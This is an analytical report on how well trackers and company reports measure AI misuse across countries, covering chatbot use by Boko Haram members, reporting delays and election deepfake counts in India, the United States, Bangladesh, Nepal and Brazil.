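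Nobody knows how many of the movement's attacks involved advice from a chatbot, or how many of those would have failed without it. Former members credited AI with improvements in how they fought, but the foreign trainers who brought the chatbots may also have brought their own expertise, and interviews can't easily separate the effects of the two. In terms of the formula, the study shows that h is above zero in one region but doesn't estimate its size.

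### Three years between the misuse and the record

The AIM's entry on Boko Haram's use of AI is dated July 2026, when the study came out. The training had started about three years earlier, and most of the use members described was in 2024. As with the Balkan fraud records, a chart of entries by date would show the misuse starting years after it did.

Before that could happen, members had to leave the group, Juelich had to find them and win their trust, and she had to finish the report. The disputed interview dates also affect how to explain the delay. If she held most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, most of the delay came after someone already knew, but if she held them in 2025 and 2026, nobody outside the movement may have asked about it for two years.

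Delays like this distort comparisons between countries even if every case eventually becomes public. Suppose two regions have equal amounts of misuse, doubling every year, but cases come to light after six months in one and three years in the other. Today's records would reflect 71% of the current level of misuse in the first region and 12.5% in the second, so misuse would look nearly six times as common in the first.

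The delay before misuse becomes public is probably longer in most places than it was in northeastern Nigeria, where a researcher with years of contacts was already working on one of the world's best-known insurgencies. The delays we know about also tend to be shorter than typical ones, because we can only measure a delay once it has ended. If another group started using chatbots in 2023 and the news takes six years to come out, nobody can include that delay in an average until 2029. But one case is weak evidence, and police who seize a group's laptops might uncover misuse much sooner.

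Juelich infers in her report that Islamic State affiliates elsewhere have probably had similar training, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its branches. She again treats Boko Haram as only the start in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Her inference is plausible but untested. If she is right, branches in places such as Somalia or Mozambique may have been using chatbots for years without anyone recording it.

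A delay of two or three years also means the evidence describes models that companies have since replaced. It is still useful for judging how well they detect misuse. None of the 20 cases includes evidence that the companies noticed these accounts in 2024.

### Where misuse happens and where analysts look

A country's appearance in the company reports is fairly good evidence that misuse happens there, because others have often confirmed it independently. The FBI warned the public about the fake law firms that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, and the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking the Chinese-language phishing group. But OpenAI often starts from such outside information, so it finds misuse most easily where others have already been looking.

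The reports are much weaker evidence about countries that don't appear, or about how countries rank. Nigeria is in the table once, as one of three countries in a case about scams. Someone who relied on that table would conclude that Nigeria's problem was fraud and would not learn that an insurgent movement had teams working with chatbots. The Boko Haram study has the opposite bias, making Nigeria one of the best-documented examples of terrorist misuse of AI largely because Juelich had spent years studying that conflict.

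Companies could partly solve this by checking a random sample of users from each country for misuse, without waiting for a tip. Anthropic already samples conversations for its usage figures, so it would not need to build much to do this. The samples would pick up lone scammers in countries that no analyst suspects, and companies could use them to estimate each country's rate of misuse instead of just listing cases. Companies would still assign VPN users to the wrong country and miss misuse of downloaded models.

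Random sampling would be almost useless for finding groups like Boko Haram. If ten teams of 20 people were among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a random sample of a million users would include, on average, 0.25 of those 200 people. Companies would still depend on tips and interviews to find such groups.

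## Election disinformation compared across countries

Elections should be easier to compare than terrorism or crime. Each has a date and a public list of candidates, so researchers can search each country's news for AI-made content in the same way. More than 60 countries voted in 2024, and several groups kept lists of cases where someone used AI in a campaign or to interfere with one. Most of these lists mix language models with voice, image and video generators, and some leave out text altogether.

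### How researchers build a tracker

DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative* gives a clear account of the process. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, worked with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation on India, South Africa, France, Mexico, Germany and the United States, as follows:

1. Researchers wrote a search for each country that combined AI terms with the names of social media platforms, parties and candidates. They adapted it to the local language and ran it through a media-monitoring service called Cision.
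2. They read the articles, picked out specific uses of AI, and counted each one once however many articles covered it.
3. They sorted the cases by type of threat, using five categories from the EU's diplomatic service and a sixth for political uses that fitted none of them. Local partners did this for India, South Africa and Mexico.

DGAP acknowledges that the list misses whatever the media did not report, particularly content that stayed on social media.

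The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, used a stricter rule for its map of election deepfakes. According to GMF's *Spitting Images*, staff found cases through Google news alerts, mainly in English, and other sources, including the AIID. They excluded text. A deepfake qualified if it received international coverage or a fact-checker analysed it. If only a small or local outlet had reported it, staff looked for a second source, such as another outlet or an expert.

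Requiring a second source is sensible, but it makes deepfakes easier to confirm in countries with many newsrooms. Suppose each outlet independently has a 20% chance of covering a given deepfake, and one country has ten outlets while another has two. The chance that at least one outlet covers it is 89% in the first country and 36% in the second, a ratio of about 2.5. The chance that at least two cover it is 62% in the first and 4% in the second, a ratio of nearly 16.

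Rest of World, a non-profit news site that covers technology outside the West, relied on people rather than searches to find cases. Contributors in each region looked for examples in local languages, checked whether AI had made them and reported on who was behind them, its features director, Victoria Turk, explains in GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024). Readers could also send in cases. This approach probably finds more cases in poorer countries than English news alerts do, but the tracker excludes North America and Western Europe, so it can't show whether poorer countries have more cases than rich ones. When Turk spoke in the spring of 2024, most entries came from Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh because those countries had already voted.

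### What the trackers found

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, provides the widest count. It covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It found 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. About 90% of the incidents involved making content, such as audio messages, images, videos and social media posts.

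The 215 incidents were concentrated in a few countries. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025), a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, lists 30 each in India and the United States and at least ten in each of six other countries. Those eight countries therefore account for at least 120 incidents, and the other 32 countries with any averaged no more than three each. Belgium, Finland, Madagascar, Mozambique and Panama were among those with the fewest. The ten countries with no incidents mostly had small populations.

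GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. Audio appeared in 69% of them, video in 55% and images in 20%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many cases combined a cloned voice with a video.

GMF found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of elections since the autumn of 2023, compared with IPIE's 80%. The two shares have different denominators. If the 30 countries where GMF found campaigns each held one election, its share is out of about 77 elections, while IPIE's is out of 50. The gap in the number of countries is smaller, at 30 for GMF and 40 for IPIE, and GMF's exclusion of text could account for some of it.

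The magazine *WIRED* kept a third list. Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, coded its 78 cases by purpose and by whether the makers meant to deceive. Princeton University's *WIRED data* gives the coding for each case, so the cases can be sorted by region.

| Region | Cases | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 25 | 11 |
| Asia | 25 | 13 |
| Europe, including Russia and Turkey | 19 | 8 |
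| Africa | 5 | 5 |
| Latin America | 4 | 2 |

Fewer than one in five of the 78 cases mainly involved text. These include chatbots that gave voters wrong information, an Indonesian consultancy that wrote candidates' speeches with AI, and a campaign that used ChatGPT to promote Rwanda's president. Of the five African cases, the Rwandan one and a network of automated accounts in Ghana seem to have involved text, and the other three were deepfakes in South Africa. A tracker with GMF's rule of leaving out text would therefore have kept only the South African cases and lost two of the three African countries.

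Two other reports study a few countries in depth. Van Damme compared Namibia, Ecuador, Germany and Singapore on political, social, economic and digital conditions and on the behaviour of those who spread disinformation. In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Heinmaa and Schaible (2025) of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, examined seven countries that voted in 2024. According to the summary, a polluted information environment was a central problem in all seven. Case studies like these can explain why a fake spread in one country, but the seven countries weren't a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across countries.

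### Who made the content and whether it did harm

IPIE could not identify the source of 46% of its incidents. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25%, foreign actors for 20% and others for 9%. According to CIVICUS, all the foreign cases were linked to malign uses, such as Russian and Chinese operations, and paid commercial firms were involved in 6%, usually on their own.

Because nearly half the sources are unknown, the foreign share could be anywhere from 20% to 66%. The trackers mostly list content under the country whose election it concerned, even if it was made abroad, so a Russian video about an American candidate counts as American. OpenAI's reports instead usually list a case under the country where the users are.

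Some of the uses were harmless or helpful. IPIE classified 69% of incidents as harmful, which leaves about 67 incidents that were not. Of the incidents involving national parties and candidates, 38% were beneficial, and 16% concerned civic outreach or accessibility. In India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi used AI to translate speeches as he gave them. In Pakistan, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used AI to produce a victory speech in his voice.

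Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of their 78 cases. Some of these were still harmful, including fake pornography of an American congresswoman, hateful advertisements by Germany's far-right party and five cases of AI systems producing false information. Excluding the cases coded as trolling or defamation, hateful rhetoric or overreliance on AI leaves 25, or 32% of the 78. That is close to IPIE's 31%, although the two groups coded different things.

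Both lists depend on what reporters chose to write about, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. IPIE (2025) says in its press release that the 69% were "portrayed as" harmful, so the figure partly measures the tone of the coverage. All five African cases involved an intent to deceive, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if half of all cases did. Selective coverage seems a more likely explanation than Africans using AI more deceptively than others, because DGAP mostly found humorous or experimental uses when it searched the South African press. A joke by a South African party probably doesn't reach an American magazine, whereas a fake video of Joe Biden threatening South Africa with sanctions does.

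About a third of IPIE's 215 incidents were not harmful, and some were not deepfakes, but CIVICUS describes them as deepfake disinformation.

### The United States and Britain

GMF logged 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 American election and four related to the British one, a ratio of nine to one. *WIRED*'s list has 24 American cases and three British ones, a similar ratio of eight to one.

The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so dividing by population reduces GMF's ratio from nine to about 1.8. The length of the campaigns could explain the rest. The British campaign lasted six weeks, while the American one, with its primaries, ran through most of the period that GMF covered. The gap could therefore exist without any difference in attention.

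It isn't clear that incident counts should be divided by population. India has more than four times as many people as the United States but the same number of IPIE incidents. Palau has about 18,000 people, so a single incident would give it a rate per person over 600 times the American rate.

There are also signs that attention inflates the American count. The Abundance Institute, which followed AI in the American election, described fake news reports and FBI statements on video that had fewer than 7,000 views. A fake with so few views would probably go unnoticed in most other countries. *WIRED*'s list also counts a flood of AI videos on TikTok as one of its three British cases, while the American list has separate entries for fake pictures of Donald Trump with Black voters and of Taylor Swift's fans supporting him.

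Nobody can say how much of the ninefold gap is due to attention without knowing how many deepfakes circulated in each country. Britain and the United States are among the easiest pairs to compare, since both hold elections in English and have large national newspapers. If even their gap is this hard to interpret, GMF's figures can't support a comparison between the United States and Mozambique.

### Whether the trackers can rank countries

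DGAP published the number of articles it searched and the number of cases it found in India, Mexico, France and South Africa. The search covered the first half of 2024, extended to 12 July for France. The last column uses approximate populations.

| | Articles | Cases | Cases per 100 articles | Cases per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Mexico | 5,934 | 48 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
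| France | 482 | 14 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| South Africa | 261 | 12 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

India has the most cases, South Africa the most per article, and Mexico the most per person. India has the fewest cases per person, and Mexico the fewest per article. Each measure is defensible, so the ranking depends on which one the researcher prefers.

More coverage doesn't always produce more cases. In the table, Mexico had nearly four times as many articles as India but fewer cases. The extra articles may repeat the same stories, or the Mexican search terms may have picked up more general commentary about AI. Four countries are too few to estimate how much coverage raises the count, so a researcher can't simply adjust for it.

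Other trackers rank countries differently. *WIRED* lists three cases each in Mexico, France and South Africa, whereas DGAP found four times as many in Mexico as in South Africa. IPIE puts India level with the United States, but DGAP found more cases in the United States than in any other country it covered, and *WIRED* lists more than twice as many in the United States as in India.

Searching in local languages seems to greatly affect how many cases are found. DGAP found 62 Indian cases in six months, twice IPIE's number for the whole year, but in France it found only 1.4 times as many as IPIE. DGAP's broader definition may explain part of the difference in both countries. DGAP warns that Indian misinformation often circulates in regional languages, where fact-checkers struggle to find it, and a larger search might have found still more cases.

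Private messages are a bigger problem. GMF notes that many of the deepfakes on its map first spread through WhatsApp groups, so they were recorded only because somebody passed them on. DGAP reports that 84% of South Africans use WhatsApp and that researchers cannot study AI content in one-to-one conversations. A country where people argue about politics on X will therefore have more recorded cases than one where they use WhatsApp, even if voters in both receive the same number of fakes.

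CIVICUS lists three reasons why a country might have few or no recorded incidents. Journalists may have covered the election less, fewer people may be online, or restrictions on free expression may discourage people from posting. In the formula N = E × h × p, the first lowers p, the second lowers E, and the third may lower both. A count of zero could therefore have different causes in a neighbour of Palau than in an authoritarian state.

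The trackers are better evidence that AI was used in a campaign than of how much it was used. If IPIE lists an incident in Madagascar, someone there probably used AI in the campaign, and the 40 countries with incidents are a minimum. The trackers can also support a rough grouping. India and the United States rank near the top of nearly every list, and better data probably wouldn't move them to the bottom. The order of the countries in between is mostly unreliable.

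### The dispute over the "deepfake election"

Before 2024, many officials and researchers expected a wave of AI-made falsehoods. Van Damme concludes that this "deepfake election" did not materialise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, also finds that the predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not occur. DGAP reaches the same conclusion about Mexico and calls AI's role in South African disinformation limited.

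Their argument relies partly on counts. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers reviewed on its platforms. The 215 incidents across 50 countries average about four per election, a tiny number compared with the amount of ordinary political falsehood.

It also rests on Simon and Altay's 2023 argument, made with Hugo Mercier, that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, so producing more of it doesn't mean that more people believe it. They also argued that realism matters less than whether a story fits what people already think, and that campaigns could already target voters through online advertising. Kapoor and Narayanan's table supports the point about supply. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, it lists a way to make the same thing without AI, such as hiring a voice actor for $200 an hour.

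The table lists that same price for a fake Biden in New Hampshire and a fake Biden in South Africa. Local actors may well be cheaper, but so are local campaigns, and the price of one clip is a poor guide to the cost of making hundreds in several languages. The argument that AI saves little money is probably weaker in poorer countries, although Van Damme notes that people in parts of the Global South still mostly use cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing or a misleading caption.

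Those who disagree mostly don't claim that AI decided elections. IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, argues in *Brave New Ballot* that early analysis of 2024 is no reason for less vigilance. Munich Security Conference analysts accept that 2024 was milder than feared but expect the risks to grow. IPIE reads its own data as evidence that campaigns are adopting AI widely, while CIVICUS cites the same data as "just 215 instances". Both can be right, because AI use had spread to 80% of countries and reporters found 215 cases. Neither figure measures how many voters saw the content.

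The more serious objection is that the findings depend on which sources are used, as in the case of Namibia. In *AI & 2024 Election Disinformation*, published by a Namibian research institute, Links (2025) says that AI-generated content was an important part of disinformation campaigns there throughout 2024. *WIRED*'s list has no Namibian case. Van Damme's study of Namibia emphasises cheapfakes that targeted Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, who won the presidency. The two Namibian accounts could be reconciled if both kinds of fake were common, but a reader who relied on an international list would not know that they differ.

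Journalists can also miss uses of AI in countries with plenty of coverage. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) studied Taiwan and India in depth and found a wider range of uses than journalists and fact-checkers there had expected. It agrees that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than predicted, but argues that looking only for deception misses much of what campaigns do with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond disinformation and deepfakes* acknowledges that its own search of news reports was unlikely to find behind-the-scenes uses.

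"The deepfake election did not happen" is a fair conclusion for the United States, India and Mexico, where many people were looking for deepfakes and large numbers of them would have been hard to miss. Few people were looking in the countries with one incident or none, so the conclusion is not justified there. These countries are numerous but mostly small, so the conclusion may hold for most of the people who voted in 2024 and still be unsupported for a large share of the countries. This evidence does not show whether AI changed any election result, which IPIE says remains difficult to measure.

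The South African sources are also not fully independent of each other, since Van Damme wrote the CIVICUS report and co-wrote the policy paper behind DGAP's page on the country. That paper attributes the limited use of AI partly to its cost. South Africa's rate of AI use is now above the world average, so this explanation may not hold at the next election.

### Missing data for 2025

CIVICUS says that comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 are unavailable because news coverage has declined. With less coverage, a tracker built from news reports has a smaller chance of recording each deepfake, so its count can fall while the number of deepfakes rises. If deepfakes doubled between 2024 and 2025 while the chance that a reporter covered each one fell by 60%, the tracker would show a 20% drop. The total would fall further because fewer countries vote in an ordinary year than in 2024.

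The German broadcaster DW reports that AI-generated content is increasingly influential in Africa and that the number of accredited fact-checking organisations there has also grown. As with the Balkan searches, African counts of election disinformation could therefore rise because more fact-checkers are looking for it, without any change in what voters see.

CIVICUS cites a 2025 report by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, as confirming that AI was still a new addition to existing influence operations and not a disruptive force by itself. Individual cases can support this description of how people use AI, but without comparable counts they can't show whether its use grew.

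Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling what people post instead of what newspapers report. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) measures how common deepfakes were on social media, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are using more AI content and not disclosing it. A rising share of AI content in a fixed sample of campaign material is much better evidence of a trend than a rising number of news stories, if the detection tools are equally good in both years.

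## Election disinformation measured within a country

Researchers who study one country's election can work in its languages and don't have to rely on international newspapers to notice fakes. They can review local fact-checks, monitor social media, or ask people to share the messages they receive. Nearly all the AI content they have counted is video, images or cloned voices. Text from language models hardly appears in the figures, probably because it is hard to recognise.

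### Three counts of AI in Bangladesh's election

Bangladesh elected a new parliament on 12 February 2026. Counts of the AI content in the campaign range from 72 to more than 800.

Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, written for the Bangladeshi fact-checking and research group Dismislab, combined reports from nine fact-checking organisations. Between 11 December 2025, when the authorities announced the election schedule, and 20 February 2026, these organisations debunked 1,185 distinct pieces of political misinformation, of which 150 (12.7%) were made or altered with AI. Of the 1,185, 528 were about the election itself, and about 12% of those (roughly 63) involved AI. These percentages are fact-check shares, the proportion of published fact-checks that concern AI-made content.

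Dismislab counts each claim once, no matter how many organisations checked it, as Das explains in *From election to Iran war*. This avoids the duplicates that inflate the AIM's counts.

The Global Voices news article *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) gives a lower figure, citing a review of fact-checks that found 72 cases of AI content about parties, politicians and the electoral process. That is close to Raso's 63, but the two lists probably contain different cases. Nearly seven in ten of Raso's AI election cases were videos, whereas the main tactic in the Global Voices cases was to make still images of politicians in invented situations. Another 20 of the 72 were photocards, graphics that imitate a news outlet's post and attribute a false quote to a politician. Photocards made with AI tools can look identical to those made with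 ordinary editing software, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which ones to count.

The highest figure comes from a direct search by Islam and Abrar, also for Dismislab, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. They picked 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, collected every video posted there and on the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts between 1 and 15 January, and kept the ones made with AI.

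| | What was counted | Period | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raso, all politics | Claims that nine organisations debunked | 11 December to 20 February | 150 of 1,185 |
| Raso, election only | The same, if directly about the election | 11 December to 20 February | About 63 of 528 |
| Global Voices | Fact-checked AI content about parties, politicians and the election | December to February | 72 |
| Islam and Abrar | AI videos from 21 Facebook pages and linked accounts | 1 to 15 January | 807 |

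The count of 807 covers 576 videos on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok. Some appeared on more than one platform, so there could be as few as 576 different videos. The 21 pages posted about 38 AI videos a day on Facebook alone. At that stage of the campaign, the nine fact-checking organisations were debunking only one or two pieces of AI content a day in the whole country.

Slow fact-checking doesn't explain most of this gap. In one of the videos, an AI-generated old man in a market says he will vote for the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) because it will give him a health card. He makes no claim about an event that a fact-checker could disprove. Other videos did contain falsehoods, such as one accusing a BNP leader of involvement in a murder. Islam and Abrar sorted the videos into election campaigning, general political promotion and other types, but gave no totals for each, so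 it is unclear how many of the 807 were disinformation.

Their search also can't show how common AI videos were in Bangladesh, because they chose pages that posted them. Their count is a good minimum for the volume of AI campaign video, and Raso's 150 is a good minimum for AI-made political falsehoods. A newspaper comparing either number with another country's would need a study that counted the same thing.

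### Nepal's monitors

Nepal held a general election on 5 March 2026. *Misinformation During Nepal's 2026 Elections*, by the Center for Media Research – Nepal, compares two sets of data from the last month of the campaign. The first contains 102 items that two Nepali fact-checking organisations published. The second contains 1,020 items that looked false or misleading to trained monitors in all seven provinces, who recorded them from their own social media timelines.

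The monitors recorded items whether or not a journalist or fact-checker chose to write about them. Of their 1,020 items, 23% contained AI-made material. The researchers say the share was much lower among fact-checked items, though they give no exact figure, and they offer two reasons for the difference. Nepali fact-checkers have few tools for detecting AI and no adequate ones for edited audio. Many posts also disappear before anyone can verify them, and archiving tools often fail to save social media posts.

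The monitors may also have made mistakes. The researchers reviewed their items, but nobody fully fact-checked them, and a monitor can mistake a badly compressed video for an AI one. Even among the 102 items that fact-checkers examined, three were accurate. The true AI share of Nepal's election misinformation could therefore be below 23%, and the gap between the two datasets could reflect the monitors' errors as well as items the fact-checkers missed.

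The researchers warn that the monitors' items are not nationally representative because they include only what appeared on the monitors' own timelines. Facebook accounted for 88% of the social media items and YouTube for less than 0.5%. That difference is probably due in part to which apps the monitors used most. The study did not cover private messages on WhatsApp, Viber, Messenger and Telegram.

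The researchers also looked back at Nepal's 2022 elections, for which they had 24 fact-checks and no documented case involving AI. They interpreted the rise from 24 to 102 fact-checks as a significant increase in misinformation. But the number of fact-checking organisations in the data doubled over the same period, so the rise per organisation was roughly twofold. The rise in AI cases is more convincing, because adding a second organisation wouldn't turn zero cases into many.

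AI-made audio in Nepali is still clumsy, and the researchers think this may have limited its use, since listeners notice the odd phrasing. Weak performance in low-resource languages makes chatbots less reliable, but it may also protect speakers of those languages from some fakes. The researchers expect this protection to fade as the tools improve in Nepali, Maithili and Bhojpuri.

### What changes a fact-check share

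It is tempting to compare Nepal's 23% with Bangladesh's 12.7% and conclude that AI played a bigger part in Nepal. A little algebra shows why that would be a mistake. Let a be the share of circulating falsehoods that are AI-made, v the chance that an AI-made falsehood gets a published fact-check, and w the same chance for any other falsehood. The fact-check share is then:

a × v / (a × v + (1 − a) × w)

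AI's share of fact-checks equals its share of falsehoods only if AI-made falsehoods are as likely as others to get a fact-check. If AI made 23% of the falsehoods in Bangladesh too, but these were half as likely as others to get a fact-check, AI's share of fact-checks would be 0.115 / (0.115 + 0.77), or 13%, almost exactly what Raso found. The two countries could therefore have had the same share of AI misinformation.

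The bias can also go the other way, because fact-checkers who choose the most popular posts will overcount AI-made images and videos. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) studied misinformation posts and counted one as viral if it was in the top 1% for its month by retweets, likes and replies. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the posts in the study, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. Pictures with false captions were slightly less common among viral posts. If 10% of false images were AI-made, about 16% of the viral ones would be.

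These two biases partly cancel, but by an amount that probably varies between countries. Fact-checkers who have good detection software and concentrate on viral posts will report a higher share than a small team that has no such software and answers readers' questions.

A share can also change because the total changes. In Bangladesh, videos fell from 51% of debunked misinformation in the last quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Das. The number of videos stayed at about 650, but the total rose from 1,292 to 1,805. The share fell because the election brought a wave of forged photocards. Since most AI fakes there were videos, the same wave would have lowered the AI share even if just as many AI fakes were circulating.

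In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa found 39 AI-made fakes in 2024 and 159 in 2025, a rise of 308%, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The AI share of Lupa's checks rose even faster, from 4.6% to 25%. These percentages imply that Lupa's total number of checks fell from about 850 to 640, which would explain the faster rise. If the total had stayed the same and Lupa had still found 159 AI fakes, the share in 2025 would have been 19%.

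The rise in the count is harder to explain away, because Lupa found four times as many AI fakes while checking fewer claims. The share with an ideological slant also grew, from about a third in 2024, when most were scams, to almost 45% in 2025. Political fakes therefore rose from roughly 13 to 71, although only 2024 had local elections. Lupa's staff may have been looking harder for AI in 2025, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

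### Counting fact-checks by language

Lupa also ran an international study of 1,294 fact-checks about AI content, in at least ten languages (Ferreira, 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*). The fact-checks came from Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for published fact-checks. The yearly number rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, with another 205 in the first three months of 2026. Of the total, 427 were in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese.

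The international study's count of AI fakes in Portuguese can't be complete. In its Brazilian study, Lupa found 198 among its own checks in 2024 and 2025, and there are other fact-checkers in Brazil, Portugal and Angola. Either the search terms missed many Portuguese cases or Google had not indexed them. The nine organisations in Bangladesh debunked 150 AI fakes in ten weeks, more than the international study found in Portuguese over several years.

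If the tool misses at least two fifths of the cases that a well-known agency publishes in Portuguese, it may miss even more from small organisations that write in Bengali or Nepali. The study is therefore better evidence that AI fakes are increasing than it is evidence of which languages have the most. Even the increase is uncertain, because Google may be indexing more fact-checks each year.

### Brazil's October 2026 election

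Brazil held the first round of its presidential election on 4 October 2026 and the run-off on 25 October. Lupa tracked AI content throughout the campaign in a project called VigIA. It recorded 920 AI-made items from 16 August to 28 September, of which 554 (60%) were deepfakes. The counts come from Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026), and the dates from Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026).

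Brazil's electoral rules ban deepfakes and require campaigns to label other AI content, but only 371 of the 920 items carried a label (Meio News, *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição*, 2026). By the eve of the run-off, Lupa's live tracker had reached 1,423 posts, 54% of them unlabelled (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026).

If both figures come from the same running count, AI posts appeared at a steady rate, about 21 a day up to 28 September and 19 a day after that, and labelling improved. The share of posts without a label fell from about 60% among the first 920 to about 44% among the roughly 500 later ones.

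The 1,423 posts cannot be compared directly with the 159 fakes that Lupa debunked in 2025. Like the 807 videos in Bangladesh, they include AI content of any kind, even labelled posts that deceived nobody. A fair comparison would need the number of the 1,423 posts that Lupa fact-checked and found false.

*A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (Caniato, 2026) reports that the main targets of deepfakes in the first round of Brazil's presidential election were the two leading candidates, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), by the Mexican fact-checker Verificado, reports that AI was most often used to fake endorsements of a candidate, in deepfakes that drew millions of views.

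Capoccia (2026) writes in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* that after Lula won the run-off, Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul it. False stories about the reliability of the vote had circulated during the campaign, some of them presented by AI avatars posing as analysts. Misinformation of this sort might do its damage after the election, by making losers less willing to accept the result. Neither a count of fakes that stops on polling day nor a study of how people voted can measure that effect.

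### What people receive on WhatsApp

Private messages are the biggest gap in all these counts. WhatsApp's share of the misinformation Lupa checked fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, but the agency thinks fakes spread to more platforms rather than becoming rarer on WhatsApp.

The first large studies of WhatsApp in India used groups that anyone could join. Garimella and Eckles searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for invitations to political groups and joined more than 5,000 of them for *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020). Up to 13% of the images in these groups during the 2019 Indian election were false or misleading, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025).

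WhatsApp offers no way to search for groups, so the researchers couldn't tell how representative their sample was. About 24% of the groups seemed to belong to the ruling BJP or to religious organizations that loosely supported it, and only 5% to the main opposition party, Congress. The BJP may have had more groups or advertised them more openly. The sampled groups were also open to strangers, which makes them very different from family chats.

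Researchers later asked people to donate their WhatsApp data, and Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built a tool for this called WhatsApp Explorer (cited in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, 2024). In Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, about 400 volunteers from villages in central and northern India contributed more than a million items from over 1,000 groups. Garimella's team examined by hand the roughly 2,000 that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, under 0.6%, were AI-made. These included pictures of a grand railway station that didn't exist and a video of a muscular monk insulting Muslims.

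This design is good at detecting items that spread widely. In a sample of 1,000 independent groups, an item that reached one in every 200 groups would have an over 99% chance of appearing at least once, while an item that reached one in 10,000 would have about a 10% chance. The real groups came from a few villages and shared members, so both figures would be lower in practice. The study therefore provides little evidence about messages aimed at narrow audiences, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Garimella also found no AI-written text, but noted that he might not have recognised it.

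During India's 2024 election, Garimella put the AI share of the content his team had seen at "maybe 1%", according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. The fact-check shares in Bangladesh and Brazil are much higher because they are shares of fact-checked falsehoods, not of all content. If 13% of the images people receive were false, as in the public Indian groups, and AI made 12% of the false ones, as in the Bangladeshi fact-checks, AI-made falsehoods would be about 1.6% of all the images people receive. A country can therefore have both a fact-check share of 12% and a prevalence of 1 or 2%.

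In the United States, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that 12.3% of the images shared on X in posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-made, about ten times the share for text. The image figure is about twenty times the one for Indian villagers, but the two are not directly comparable. The Indian data came from a private messaging app a year earlier and covered only viral items, which people checked by eye. The American study scored millions of posts with detection software, which can mislabel real images. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of real images and caught every AI-made one, the true share would be under 8%. In the American study, 10% of the people who posted images shared 80% of the AI-made ones.

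Nobody appears to have repeated the village study since AI video became cheap and convincing. Lupa and Dismislab found so much AI content in 2025 and 2026 that the 2023 figure is probably far too low for today.

### How campaigns in India and Taiwan used AI

For *Generative Propaganda*, researchers interviewed 72 people for 64 hours around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, asking what they had done or seen. Unlike counting fakes, this approach doesn't assume that researchers know what to look for. The Taiwanese interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against propaganda. In India the researchers also spoke to people who make political content, such as consultants and influencers.

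They sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a comic Bollywood scene | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark |

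Fact-checkers mostly record cases in the bottom right of the table, and the interviewees had seen few of these. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose because they feared prosecution. Influencers with a reputation to protect also feared losing clients. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, because supporters "do not care whether the image is real".

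The AI voters in the Bangladeshi videos don't fit anywhere in the table because they portray invented citizens rather than a candidate. They are closer to what the researchers call distortion, making an opinion look more common than it is. Interviewees in Taiwan worried more about distortion than about outright lies.

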